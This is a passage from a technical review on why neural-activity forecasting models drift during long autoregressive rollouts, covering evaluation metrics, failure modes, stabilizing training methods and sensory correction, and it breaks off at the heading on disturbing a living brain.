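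Lu and colleagues found that forecasts of real brain recordings can settle on the average. They filmed the surface of the mouse cortex at 35 frames per second in five sessions of about 25 minutes, averaged the signal within each of four regions, and tested 12 forecasting models and two simple baselines. The error of the baseline that repeats the last frame kept rising. The errors of the two models they examined most closely leveled off at the error of the other baseline, which predicts the average of past activity. One of these models, a classical autoregressive model, came within 5% of that level after 1.3 seconds, and the other, a direct Transformer called PatchTST, did so after 1.8 seconds. Each model's predicted range of likely values also widened until it matched the spread of the training data. Lu and colleagues conclude that the best current forecasts are informative for about 1.5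 seconds and that nobody yet knows whether better models could forecast further ahead.

The autoregressive model's forecast is mathematically certain to decay to the average. In the simplest case, the model predicts that the next deviation from the average will be a fixed fraction of the current one, say 0.9. Its forecast after k steps is then 0.9^k times the last recorded deviation, which falls below 10% after 22 steps, or 0.6 seconds at 35 frames per second. The average is the best forecast once the last recorded deviation no longer helps predict the activity, but a simulation that settles there lacks the fluctuations of real brain activity. The model would keep fluctuating if each step drew a random value from the predicted distribution instead of taking its mean, but its error against the recording would be higher.

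The formula also changes how to read some of the scores from Duan and colleagues. They rescaled every neuron's signal to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a model that always predicts 0 has a squared error of about 1. On the mouse data, the recursive Transformer's error was 1.01, so always predicting the average would have done about as well, even though the model scored 0.31 against copying. The best model, POCO, had an error of 0.84, about 16% better than predicting the average. On the larger of the worm datasets, the recursive Transformer's error was 1.52, worse than predicting the average but below the 2 expected of output that has normal variance but is unrelated to the recording. These comparisons are approximate because the errors are averages over 16 steps and the variance in the test stretches may differ somewhat from that of the whole session.

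### Measures that favor the wrong model

On spike data, absolute error can favor forecasts that barely correlate with the real counts. On the mouse benchmark, a forecast that copies the last bin has an absolute error of 0.260, lower than the 0.283 of the best deep network, but its weighted correlation with the real spike counts is −0.003. A linear model that uses only each neuron's own history has an even lower error, 0.253, with a correlation of 0.001. Minnick and colleagues explain that most 50-millisecond bins contain no spikes, so copying usually predicts zero, which is usually correct.

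Absolute error can favor a model that always predicts silence over one that knows a neuron's true firing rate. Suppose a neuron's spike counts are Poisson with a mean of λ = 0.2 spikes per bin. Always predicting zero gives an average absolute error of 0.2, while predicting the true rate of 0.2 in every bin gives 2λe^(−λ), or about 0.33. This happens because predicting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median spike count of a rarely firing neuron is zero. Someone who chose between rollouts by absolute error could therefore easily pick one that had fallen silent.

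The zebrafish model of Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues predicts the next step with an absolute error below 0.02. That error is hard to judge without knowing how often the neurons fire. If the average firing probability were 0.02 per step, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 0.02. The group also found that each neuron's average predicted probability closely matches its real average, but a model that output only those averages would pass this check too.

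Correlation has the opposite weakness, since it ignores scale. If every simulated neuron fired at ten times its recorded rate at every moment, the correlation with the recording would still be perfect. A rollout could be far along toward runaway excitation before its correlation fell.

Because recordings contain noise, researchers often estimate a ceiling, the highest score that any model could reach. These estimates can also mislead. Yin and colleagues estimated ceilings of 0.39, 0.74 and 0.51 for their three fMRI datasets by checking how well two halves of the data agree. On this basis, they report that their 20-step rollouts capture between 54% and 76% of the predictable structure. But their one-step scores of 0.56, 0.91 and 0.62 are all above the ceilings. A likely reason is that such a ceiling measures the part of the response that repeats from one stretch of data to another, while a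 model given someone's recent brain activity can also predict activity that occurs only once. The percentages therefore overstate how much of the predictable structure the rollouts capture.

In the most direct attempt to check the statistical fidelity of a population model, Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues projected predicted and real brain states into a few dimensions with PCA and UMAP, and found that the two clouds of points largely overlap. They take this as evidence that the model has learned the distribution of brain activity. But the model predicted only one step ahead each time, starting from four seconds of real recording. Copying the last frame would produce an almost perfect overlap, because every copied frame is a real brain state. Making the same comparison after a minute of rollout would seriously test whether the simulation stays on the data manifold.

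They also trained a second network to predict the fish's behavior from four successive brain states. Its predictions correlate at 0.42 with the behavior of a fish it had not trained on. When they gave it random patterns of activity, it predicted only a small part of the fish's normal range of behaviors. The network could therefore help detect when a long rollout has drifted into meaningless activity, because the range of predicted behaviors should shrink in the same way.

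Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge the limits of absolute error in their own benchmark and suggest adding measures of physical realism, such as how closely each signal resembles itself a moment later and how its power is divided between fast and slow rhythms. *Energy-based Autoregressive Generation for Neural Population Dynamics* goes further toward measuring realism than any of the forecasting benchmarks, by comparing the spike statistics of generated and recorded activity.

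### Three ways a rollout ends

Sooner or later, a rollout stops following the recording. What it does afterward falls into one of three broad classes.

In a blow-up, activity climbs to values that no brain produces. It is the population-model version of the runaway excitation in single-neuron models. When Duan and colleagues adapted a network designed for one-step prediction to longer forecasts, training was unstable until they limited how strongly neurons could influence one another and normalized the input. A blow-up is harder to see in models whose output has a maximum. In a model of firing probabilities, it would appear as a large share of neurons stuck near a probability of 1.

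In a collapse, activity settles into a constant or a repeating cycle. The constant is often the average, as in the forecasts of Lu and colleagues. A cycle can arise in any model that feeds back its single best guess. If the inputs are whole spike counts with an upper limit, the number of possible input windows is finite, so some window must eventually recur, and everything after it then repeats. With hundreds of neurons, there are too many possible windows for this guarantee to matter much in practice, but a model that damps most deviations can still fall into a short cycle quickly.

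When a model receives real stimuli throughout a rollout, its scores can hide a collapse. Yin and colleagues trained a version of their model that received the film but no brain activity. Over 20 steps, it reached pattern correlations of 0.14, 0.31 and 0.19 on the three datasets, compared with 0.21, 0.56 and 0.30 for the full model. A rollout that had lost all information about the person's starting state could therefore still score well above zero, because its activity would keep changing with the film.

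In the third ending, the simulated neurons fire at normal rates with normal correlations, but their activity is unrelated to what the real neurons did in the recording. Even a perfect model of a chaotic brain ends up here, so this is the only one of the three endings that could be acceptable in a long simulation.

| Ending | Squared error against the recording, with the brain's variance set to 1 | Correlation with the recording | What would reveal it |
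|---|---|---|---|
| Blow-up | above 2, often still rising | can stay high at first, then near zero | firing rates |
| Collapse to a constant | 1, or more if the constant is not the average | undefined, since nothing varies | variance over time |
| Collapse to a cycle | 2 if the swings have the right size | near zero | sharp peaks at a few frequencies |
| Plausible but unrelated | 2 | near zero | no measure of ordinary statistics |

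A rollout that settles into a cycle of the right size has the same error and correlation as one that produces healthy activity unrelated to the recording, but the cycle would be visible in the spectrum. In the last row, even if the statistics are good, the simulated activity may no longer belong to the same individual or may not add up to a coherent course of thought.

### Seconds compared with an hour

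The longest recursive rollouts in these studies last 40 seconds, or 20 steps of two seconds each. They come from the HAD dataset of Yin and colleagues, and the model received the true video throughout. An hour is 90 times as long. For spikes, the longest rollout here lasts one second and has 20 steps. An hour would be 3,600 times as long and take 72,000 steps.

The recordings would have allowed much longer rollouts. Each held-out session of the HAD dataset lasts about 20 minutes and each held-out episode of CineBrain about 36, so a rollout could have been compared with a recording at every moment for up to half an hour. Detecting a blow-up or a collapse doesn't require a matching recording, because a simulated firing rate of 400 spikes per second is wrong whatever the real neuron was doing.

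Computing time is not much of an obstacle either, at least for models of this size. Minnick and colleagues timed five of their networks on one graphics card. The fastest took 0.6 milliseconds to compute the next step for 512 inputs at once, and the slowest took 6.4 milliseconds. At those speeds, 512 parallel hour-long rollouts would take about 45 seconds to 8 minutes, if drawing the spikes and updating the window add little. Those rollouts would be enough to estimate escape times for a population of more than a thousand neurons, the way Gerhard and colleagues did for single neurons.

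## Training methods that keep a rollout stable

The easiest way to keep a rollout stable for longer is to train the model differently on the same recordings. Modelers can change the training inputs, replace the one-step loss, or restrict the dynamics the model can represent. Researchers have tested most of these changes on text, robots and simulated physics, but only a few on neural data.

### Training on the model's own output

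Under teacher forcing, a model never trains on an input that contains its own mistakes. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) changed this in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* by choosing the input at random at every training step. The model receives the true previous item with probability p, and otherwise an item it has just generated. Training starts with p near 1, because an untrained model generates almost random output, and p then falls on a fixed schedule.

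On a captioning task with 75,000 training images, scheduled sampling raised CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with human-written ones, from 89.5 to 92.1. A model that always trained on its own output scored only 49.7. A control run that drew the replacement words uniformly at random still scored 90.9, so roughly half of the gain came from having some wrong words in the input, regardless of their source.

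Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) adapted DAgger to time series in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*. In DAgger, an expert labels the states the learner reaches. Their version, Data as Demonstrator, uses the recording instead of an expert. A first model trains on recorded pairs of successive states. It then runs on its own output from the start of each recorded stretch, and the algorithm pairs the state it reaches at step t with the recorded state at step t + 1. The algorithm adds these pairs to the training data, trains a new model on everything, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the modeler keeps the version with the lowest error on held-out stretches.

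Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues applied the method to linear models, including models of a real slot car on a track, in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*. On one recording, the ordinary fit had a largest multiplier of 1.0122 per step, enough to magnify an error 38-fold over 300 steps. Data as Demonstrator lowered the multiplier to 0.9986 and cut the error at 300 steps from 0.541 to 0.029. On a second recording, where the ordinary fit was already good, the error fell only from 0.0087 to 0.0079, and the ordinary fit did better at some shorter horizons.

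They also prove that, after enough rounds, one of the models does about as well on the states it reaches itself as the best single model does on all the collected pairs. This guarantee is weak if no model can fit the collected pairs, which happens when similar inputs have conflicting targets.

### Pairing a drifted state with the recorded next step

Both methods are likely to produce conflicting targets in brain data because they change the input but keep the recorded next step as the target, even when the simulation has taken a different but valid course.

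*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives the example of a system whose state is set to heads or tails by a coin flip and never changes. A perfect model flips its own coin, so half the time its result differs from the real one. If the model gets heads and the real system gets tails, training pairs the model's heads with the real system's next state, tails, and counts the correct prediction that heads stays heads as an error.

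The damage from scheduled sampling is easy to calculate. In the step after the flip, the input is the true result with probability p and the model's own result otherwise. After an input of heads, the model therefore minimizes its loss by predicting heads with probability (1 + p)/2. With p = 0.5 that is 75%, and a simulation that used this probability at every step would keep its state for four steps on average.

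When a person is hesitating between two equally likely answers, the model may generate activity for no even though the recorded person says yes. Training it to match the recording then teaches it to continue a no as if it had been a yes. Enough such pairs would make a simulated person drop decisions as soon as they are made, even with normal firing rates throughout.

Talvitie notes that the problem affects any method that compares sampled rollouts with what happened. But for deterministic systems, Talvitie proves that if the simulated actions follow a plan that ignores the state, the error a model makes from its own drifted states is a tighter guide to its usefulness than ordinary one-step error. The example is a video game with small moving targets, where the model sees one frame at a time and so cannot know which way a target is moving. The model with the lowest one-step error made the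 targets dissolve within a few frames. Another model had the same errors on real frames, but its rollout stayed intact because it made sensible predictions from its own faulty frames.

The same half-second of activity from some of a brain's neurons can lead to different next bins, so a rollout may not match the recording. Chaos can cause the same mismatch without randomness, but it takes longer. If errors grow by a factor of L = 1.05 per step, an error of 0.01 takes about 47 steps, or 2.4 seconds, to reach 0.1. Restarting rollouts from a recorded state every second or two would keep most of the training pairs roughly right.

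A multi-step loss scores a whole stretch of rollout at once. Hocker and Park, for example, used a likelihood over several future steps, which curbed runaway firing in single-neuron models. *AROpt* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) trains forecasting models for series such as electricity use and road traffic on several successive blocks of rollout. Each block counts half as much as the one before it, so the fifth has 1/16 the weight of the first. If a block has a smaller error than the one before it, which the researchers treat as a sign of inconsistency, its influence on training drops by a further 20%. Models trained on 96-step blocks could then forecast 720 steps by rollout, often better than larger models built for that horizon. Most of these series have strong daily cycles, which makes them easier to forecast far ahead than brain activity.

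Over long stretches, squared error is lower for a flat line than for a perfect model of a chaotic system, so training on it can remove the fluctuations from the simulation. The discount also reduces this risk.

### Noise on the inputs

A simpler method adds random noise to the recorded input but leaves the target unchanged. The model then trains on inputs slightly off the data manifold, with targets on it, and learns to return to the manifold.

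The effect on the multiplier L can be worked out for a linear model with one bin of context and a squared-error loss. Let m be the brain's true multiplier in some direction, s the standard deviation of the brain's activity in that direction, and σ the standard deviation of the added noise. The model learns the multiplier

m · s² / (s² + σ²)

The table applies this to three directions, with normal activity along the manifold as the unit.

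| Direction | True multiplier | Spread s | Learned with σ = 0.01 | Learned with σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the manifold, chaotic | 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Off the manifold, reached by the brain's own noise | 0.8 | 0.017 | 0.59 | about 0 |
| Off the manifold, never reached | unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training with small noise makes the model contract toward the manifold and leaves the chaos along it almost unchanged, and a long rollout needs both. But large noise removes the chaos. In this example, the learned multiplier drops below 1 once σ exceeds about 22% of the normal spread.

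*Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (Wikner, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) tested input noise on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos spread out in space. The model was a reservoir computer, a large random network in which training adjusts only the output weights. Without noise or another stabilizing method, the rollouts were unstable. With input noise, they appeared to be stable indefinitely, and their long-run statistics closely matched the true system's. Other stabilizing methods worked in some cases but gave less accurate forecasts and statistics. The group also derived a penalty that approximates the average effect of many small noise samples without drawing any, which makes it faster to tune the strength.

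The argument for noise is heuristic, because it concerns the model during training, when recorded data still drive it, whereas the model must be stable when it runs freely. *Stable by Construction* (2026), a study of learned physics simulators, finds that noise encourages stability only in the regions and directions it reaches. Noise of 0.01 per neuron covers every direction of a thousand-neuron population, but extends only a few hundredths along each. An error that has grown to 0.1 in one direction is therefore far outside anything the model trained on.

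In practice, modelers often use very little noise. *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 to normalized inputs. It adds no noise during the first 10% of training, so that the model can learn the basic pattern, or during the last 20%, while the model refines its predictions.

For spikes, the equivalent of input noise would be to add or delete a few at random, but this can teach the model something false. London and colleagues estimated that an extra spike in a real cortex sets off many more. If the modeler adds a spike to the input and keeps the recorded target, the model is trained on an extra spike that has no effect. A little of this noise slightly weakens the effect of a spike in the model. A lot would produce a stable simulation whose neurons barely influence one another.

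### Mixing the model's state with the data

Training on long rollouts has a numerical problem as well as a statistical one. Gradient-based training adjusts each parameter according to how much a small change in it would alter the loss. In a rollout, the effect of an early change grows by a factor of L at every later step. With L = 1.05, it grows about 17,000-fold in 200 steps, or 10 seconds of activity. The gradients explode, and training becomes erratic or fails.

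Hess and colleagues explain that a model that correctly reproduces a chaotic system must have exploding gradients, whatever its design, because the same product of matrices determines both the gradient's growth and the largest Lyapunov exponent. Some networks avoid exploding gradients by keeping that exponent at or below zero, but those networks cannot be chaotic.

In sparse teacher forcing, the model runs on its own output for a fixed number of steps before a state derived from the data replaces its own, so errors compound only between replacements. For a recording of human brain waves, Hess and colleagues used an interval of 41 steps, about the time a small deviation takes to double at the Lyapunov exponent measured in that recording (0.017 per step).

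Their own method, generalized teacher forcing, corrects the state a little at every step:

state used for the next step = (1 − α) · model's state + α · state derived from the data

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary teacher forcing, and α = 0 gives a free rollout. In between, every factor in the gradient is multiplied by 1 − α. If one step can stretch a deviation by at most a factor of σ_max, then α = 1 − 1/σ_max guarantees that the gradient does not explode, however long the sequence. When σ_max is 1.05, an α of about 0.05 is enough.

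The mixing also reduces the problem of wrong targets, because the simulation stays close to the recording. With L = 1.05, α = 0.1 and a fresh error of 0.01 per step, the deviation levels off at about 0.18. The model is still exposed to its own errors during training, and the recorded next step remains a reasonable target for them. Hess and colleagues found the guaranteed value of α too cautious in practice, so they start at α = 1 and lower it as training proceeds, using an estimate from the data.

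The brain-wave recording was 60 seconds of electrical activity measured by 64 electrodes on one resting person's scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). After training, each model started from one recorded state and ran on its own output for a long time. The table gives the median of 20 training runs, and lower is better in every column.

| Model and training | Mismatch in states visited | Mismatch in frequency spectrum (0 to 1) | Error 20 steps ahead |
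|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, generalized teacher forcing | 2.1 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Same network, sparse teacher forcing | 14 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Related larger network, sparse forcing of recorded channels | 3 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Reservoir computer | 14 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Standard recurrent network (LSTM) | 30 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

When trained with sparse forcing, the small network was more than twice as accurate 20 steps ahead as when trained with generalized forcing, but its long-run behavior was far worse. Choosing between the two methods by forecast error would have meant picking the wrong one for a simulation. With most of the other methods, the network's output settled into a constant or diverged.

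This is some of the best evidence that a model trained on human brain activity can run on its own output with roughly the right statistics. But it comes from one minute of one person's resting activity, and scalp electrodes record the summed signal of huge numbers of neurons. Hess and colleagues did not get similar gains when they applied generalized forcing to the larger network. They also did not tune the interval for sparse forcing.

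### Training on long-run statistics

A modeler can train a model so that the statistics of its rollout match those of the recording, instead of correcting the rollout's path. Arribas and colleagues did this for single neurons by penalizing the mismatch between simulated and recorded spike trains. *Fitting summary statistics of neural data with a differentiable spiking network simulator* (Bellec, Wang and colleagues, 2021) did it for a population of 69 neurons in the visual cortex of a monkey that watched the same 30-second film 120 times.

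Their loss has up to three parts. The first is the ordinary likelihood. The second compares each neuron's simulated and recorded firing at each moment of the film, averaged across repetitions. The third compares noise correlations, which measure how much two neurons' activity varies together from one repetition to the next. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a small change in a parameter often changes no spikes and gives training no useful gradient. The group kept all-or-nothing spikes in the simulation but computed the gradients as if each spike depended smoothly on how close the neuron was to firing.

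| Training objective | Average firing: correlation with recording | Noise correlations: R² | Test loss (negative log-likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.67 | −0.91 | 0.370 |
| Average firing only | 0.72 | −3.3 | 0.44 |
| Average firing and noise correlations | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.370 |

An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and a negative R² means the model does worse than giving every pair of neurons the same average correlation. The models in the first and last rows predict the next bin equally well, but the correlations are badly wrong in one and nearly right in the other. Runaway trials do not explain the likelihood-only model's failure, because its R² was still −0.78 after the group discarded trials with extreme firing.

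Likelihood probably overestimates the correlations because some neurons were not recorded. Bellec and colleagues tested this by building an artificial network and fitting models to its activity. When the data included every neuron, likelihood alone recovered the correlations well. When the data covered only 69 of the network's 500 neurons, likelihood overestimated them, as it had for the monkey. Adding the statistics to the loss corrected the correlations (R² of 0.95), but the fitted connections bore little relation to the real ones. The connections became much more accurate only when the model included simulated hidden neurons. A model can therefore produce rollouts with the right statistics even when its connections are wrong, and such a model may respond wrongly to new conditions.

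Another limit is that the method constrains only the statistics the modeler chooses. In the second row of the table, training on average firing alone matched average firing best but produced correlations close to zero. A population of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so the modeler can include only a small fraction of the possible statistics. The comparison also needs enough data to measure each statistic. The monkey saw the film 120 times, but everyday experience doesn't repeat exactly.

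Computing cost is a smaller obstacle. A trial run with 4,995 mouse neurons from 20 sessions took about 36 hours on one graphics card.

### Predicting many steps at once

A model that predicts a block of bins in one pass feeds its output back less often. With 50-millisecond bins, an hour-long rollout takes 72,000 predictions if the model predicts one bin at a time, but only 3,600 if each prediction covers a second. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) describes direct multi-step prediction as a partial way around compounding error. It is partial because errors still compound from block to block.

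Training on several steps at once can help even in an ordinary rollout. Esmail and colleagues compared otherwise identical versions of their earthquake model on 10,000 simulated events. Training the model to predict the next four pieces of the signal together, instead of one, accounted for almost all of the 0.042 gain over the baseline in median correlation with the true waves. A loss on the frequency content of neighboring blocks added a little more. This loss compares the strength of each frequency but ignores its timing, so it cannot penalize a wave that comes out upside down, and some still did. A statistics loss that uses the power of brain rhythms would also miss errors in their phase.

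Predicting a long block at once avoids passing errors from step to step within the block, but it is difficult for spikes because the model must draw all the counts in the block jointly. One second of activity from 1,000 neurons in 50 ms bins is 20,000 spike counts. If the model draws each bin separately from its predicted average, a neuron that should either burst for the whole second or stay silent will fire on and off instead.

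In robotics, the counterpart is action chunking, where a policy outputs a block of actions and the robot carries them out without using new sensor readings. Simchowitz and colleagues had found that chunking can avoid exponential error growth in their example. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved this more generally for robots whose state settles down by itself. A learned policy that reacts at every step can amplify a deviation each time. With chunking, the deviation has time to die down before the policy next receives the robot's state.

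Their proof needs two kinds of stability. First, when the actions don't depend on the system's state, two runs with the same actions must converge. A neural rollout meets this condition trivially, because a window of 10 bins contains only the model's last 10 outputs, so two runs with the same outputs have identical windows after 10 bins. Second, the system must be stable with the expert in control, which for a neural rollout means that nearby brain states converge. If the brain's dynamics are chaotic, they don't meet this condition. Chunking may still make the simulated activity more plausible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the brain's.

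### Networks that cannot blow up

A modeler can also build stability into the network. Hess and colleagues use a version of their network with the form

next state = A · state + a term of limited size

where A shrinks every state. If A shrinks states by at least 10% per step and the other term never exceeds 1, the state can never stay above 10. Nothing in this design prevents small deviations from growing inside that range, so the network can still be chaotic. But a limit of this sort is weak protection against unrealistic activity, as the single-neuron models with their cap of 500 spikes per second showed.

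A stronger constraint forces the network to contract everywhere, so that L is below 1 in all directions at every state. Errors then stay small, as in the first example of the error recursion, but every other difference between two states shrinks too. With L = 0.9, if two rollouts start from different states and receive the same input and random draws, the difference between them shrinks by 99% after 44 steps, or 2.2 seconds. With constant input and no random draws, the network settles into a single constant state.

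A network that contracts everywhere loses the influence of its past, although random draws keep the simulation moving and its firing rates could be normal. Real differences between a person's moods or decisions would fade at the same rate as the errors. To keep even half of a difference for one minute, a direction in the network's state needs a per-step multiplier of at least 0.9994. A lasting choice between two options needs two separate stable states, and a network that contracts everywhere has only one.

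A modeler would have to know where the manifold is to limit the contraction to directions off it. Small input noise and generalized teacher forcing approximate its location from the data.

### Which objectives favor the right long-run behavior

A model can become too contracting even when nobody imposes it. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, show this with a model so small that the effect of training is easy to see. It looks up the recorded state nearest to its current one and computes

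next state = α · (current state − nearest recorded state) + the state that followed it in the recording

Here α is the multiplier L for the distance to the recording, and is unrelated to the mixing weight in generalized teacher forcing. With α = 0, the model copies the recording. With α between 0 and 1, the model never moves further from the recording. With α above 1, deviations grow until a different recorded state becomes the nearest, and if the activity stays within bounds, it is chaotic.

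The group fitted this model to 54 simulated chaotic systems in two ways. Minimizing one-step squared error usually gave an α below 1, so those models were not chaotic, although every true system was. Choosing the α whose long rollouts best matched the distribution of states gave a median of about 1.01. Across systems, the models' largest Lyapunov exponents correlated with the true ones at 0.90 under the long-run objective and 0.18 under the one-step objective. One-step training gave better forecasts at intermediate lengths.

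Herz and colleagues found that their retuned networks became too stable after training on the likelihood of short stretches. In a second version, they adjusted only the assumed amount of noise. This also raised the likelihood of unseen data, and the network's long-run behavior stayed the same because its dynamics hadn't changed. A modeler could therefore use the likelihood to set the noise level and another objective to set the dynamics.

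The networks that Herz and colleagues started from had been trained with sparse teacher forcing. The 2026 evidence thus suggests that neither forcing at every step nor maximizing likelihood on short stretches is enough to train a model that must run for long. Forcing works much better when it lets errors develop for a while before correcting them. All of these systems were simulated, most with only a few variables, and the closest evidence for brains is still the minute of EEG.

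### Models pretrained on other systems

The two-parameter model is a simplified version of DynaMix, a network of about 10,000 parameters trained on about 600,000 trajectories from 34 simulated systems. Given a stretch of data from a system it was not trained on, DynaMix continues the data without further training and reproduces the system's long-run statistics well. Large general-purpose forecasting models mostly fail at this. According to Hemmer and colleagues, they usually settle into a constant or repeat the data they were given.

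Repetition would be hard to detect in a brain model, because a model that replays a two-hour recording has the right firing rates and correlations and would pass tests of ordinary statistics. The group proves that pure copying always ends in a cycle taken from the recording.

Pretraining is attractive for brain data because each person's recordings are short, but recordings from other people are plentiful. How much the pretrained knowledge contributes is less clear. When Hemmer and colleagues fixed α at 1.006, a value estimated from other systems, their tiny model needed no fitting and performed about as well as models trained on each system. Nearly all its information about a new system came from the stretch of data it was given. This works if the data pass close to every state the simulation will reach. With 1,000 neurons, the nearest recorded state will often be far from the simulated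 one.

The same study includes a small test of what happens there, using a two-variable system that settles into a regular cycle. The group started the model away from the cycle. Copying failed, and so did α = 1, with which the simulation ran parallel to the cycle without returning to it. The model described the surrounding region better, though still imperfectly, after α was refitted on one additional short trajectory that began off the cycle and approached it.

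### Recoveries that no recording contains

The extra trajectory supplied information that changing the training could not. Some robots are unstable without the expert's control, and no choice of policy rules out exponential error growth for them. For these robots, Zhang and colleagues collect new data by disturbing the expert during the demonstrations and recording how it recovers.

The recordings are fixed and don't show how the brain would recover from the model's errors, so each method relies on an assumption about that recovery. Training with input noise assumes that the brain returns to the manifold in the next time bin. Data as Demonstrator assumes that it returns to the recorded path. Pretraining on other people assumes that this person recovers as they do. Each method can keep a rollout plausible, and in the example of the two neurons on a circle, each would favor the model that damps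 deviations over the one that lets them grow.

If a rollout drifts into anger more intense than anything the person felt in the scanner, the training method affects what happens next. With a model trained on noisy inputs, the simulated anger may fade a moment later. With a pretrained model, it may fade over ten minutes, as it does in most people. The real person might have stayed angry for a week and ended a friendship over it. The recording is equally consistent with all three outcomes.

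## Correction from outside the model

A living brain never runs on its own output alone, because its senses constantly supply new information. While the person is alive, researchers can also stimulate the brain to see how it recovers, or record it and reset the model to match the recording. A model running only on its own output gets none of this correction, though a modeler could add some of it.

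### How input erases errors

If two copies of a network start in slightly different states and receive the same input, the difference between them shrinks until their states match, provided the input controls the network strongly enough. *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (Takasu and Aoyagi, 2023) shows that the copies converge if and only if the largest conditional Lyapunov exponent is negative. This exponent is again the average growth rate of a small deviation, but measured while a particular input drives the network. A network that is chaotic without input can therefore still have its errors shrink when it receives input.

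Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, simulated 1,000 randomly connected neurons whose activity was chaotic without input, then gave every neuron an input that rose and fell four times a second. At a strength of 0.04, the neurons followed the rhythm with chaotic fluctuations on top. At 0.2, the chaos disappeared. The same strength suppressed the chaos between about 3 and 7 cycles per second but not at faster rhythms, and at 20 cycles per second the input had to be more than twice as strong. According to *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020), fluctuating input suppresses chaos partly through saturation: it drives more neurons close to their minimum or maximum activity, where a small change in input barely changes their output.

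The input also has to reach enough neurons. Takasu and Aoyagi found that the fraction needed depends only on how chaotic the network is without input. Input to about 7% of the neurons was enough in a mildly chaotic network, but for a strongly chaotic one their formula gives a threshold of about 44%, below which no input suppresses the chaos, however strong. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) reports that the input must be much stronger if all neurons receive the same input, because inhibition within the network cancels most of it. A detailed scene should therefore correct a simulation better than a change in overall brightness. All of these results come from networks with random connections and don't show how much of a real cortex everyday sights and sounds control in this way.

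In a rollout, the two copies are the brain and an imperfect model of it. Input can make old errors fade, but the model still adds a new error at every step. If the input lowers the multiplier L from 1.05 to 0.95, the error from a constant bias of 0.01 per step levels off at 0.2 instead of continuing to grow. Randomly sampled spikes also keep the model's activity from matching the brain's. In the zebrafish and fMRI rollouts that received the true stimulus at every step, the stimulus may have helped old errors fade.

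Input erases useful information along with the errors. Once a network has fully synchronized with its input, its state depends only on recent sights and sounds, so a worry the person had before the film started would be gone. To hold memories and intentions, a simulated person needs some directions in the network's state space that the input doesn't control, and errors persist in those directions too.

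### What an isolated cortex does

Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy by hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects the diseased part of the cortex from the rest of the brain. The tissue stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) examined 10 such children, seven of whom had a whole hemisphere disconnected. They compared EEG recorded while the children were awake, before surgery and 7 to 35 months after it.

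The isolated cortex stayed active without firing out of control, producing large, slow waves of fewer than two cycles per second while the child was awake and the other hemisphere showed normal waking activity. The group measured how steeply power falls from slow to fast rhythms in each recording and compared the results with EEG from 44 healthy children. By this measure, the isolated cortex fell between the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep, and nine of the ten values lay outside the waking range.

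Earlier fMRI studies of disconnected hemispheres found that activity in groups of regions still rose and fell together much as it does in a healthy brain. Such correlations also survive in coma and under anesthesia. A rollout without input could therefore show the same correlations while in a state that has little in common with being awake.

Besides removing sensory input, the operation cuts the connections to the thalamus and brainstem, which help keep the cortex awake. The tissue was also diseased, and its activity already resembled light sleep before surgery. The recordings therefore can't show what sensory deprivation alone would do, but they suggest that a large piece of cortex does not sustain waking activity by itself. If so, a cortical model that trains only on waking recordings and produces waking activity for hours without any input is not reproducing what the cortex would do.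 To reproduce it, the model would have to enter a state missing from its training data.

### A simulated body adds a second loop

The simplest way to give a rollout sensory input is to replay what the person saw and heard. This works only while the simulated person acts as the real one did. If the real person looked at a face on the left and the simulated one turns toward a door on the right, the replayed video still shows the face.

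A simulated body and world would avoid this mismatch. *Mus siliconus* (Oota, Yokota and Mori, 2026) describes a digital mouse of this kind, which is so far only a proposal. Its neural activity would drive muscles on a skeleton reconstructed from scans, the movement would change the animal's contact with its surroundings, and signals of touch and body position would feed back into the neural activity.

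Simulated sensory input lacks much of what the real input contained. A person who picks up a cup sees it and also feels its weight, its temperature and its pressure on the fingers. A virtual cup that supplies only the image creates a combination of inputs that never occurred in the recordings, so the model faces a distribution shift before it has made any error of its own. Hunger, heartbeat and breathing are even harder to supply, and many recordings didn't measure them.

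The body also changes the condition for forgetting errors. Two copies converge if they receive the same input, but an embodied model's input depends on its own actions. Suppose an error in activity shrinks by 10% per step under fixed input. The error also changes the movement, the movement changes what the model sees, and the altered input adds k times the error back:

e(t+1) = 0.9 · e(t) + k · e(t)

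If k = 0.15, the multiplier is 1.05, and a model that was stable while watching films becomes unstable once it can act. If k = −0.2, the multiplier falls to 0.7. The value of k is negative when sensory input exposes the mistake and prompts a correction, as when someone reaching for a cup sees that their hand has missed it. Real sensory signals arrive with a delay, so the error has changed by the time the correction is made, which makes correcting it harder.

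The sign of k differs between activities. Reaching and balancing come with quick, reliable corrections. In conversation, an unusually curt reply may provoke a curt answer, which makes the next reply worse.

### Disturbing a living brain

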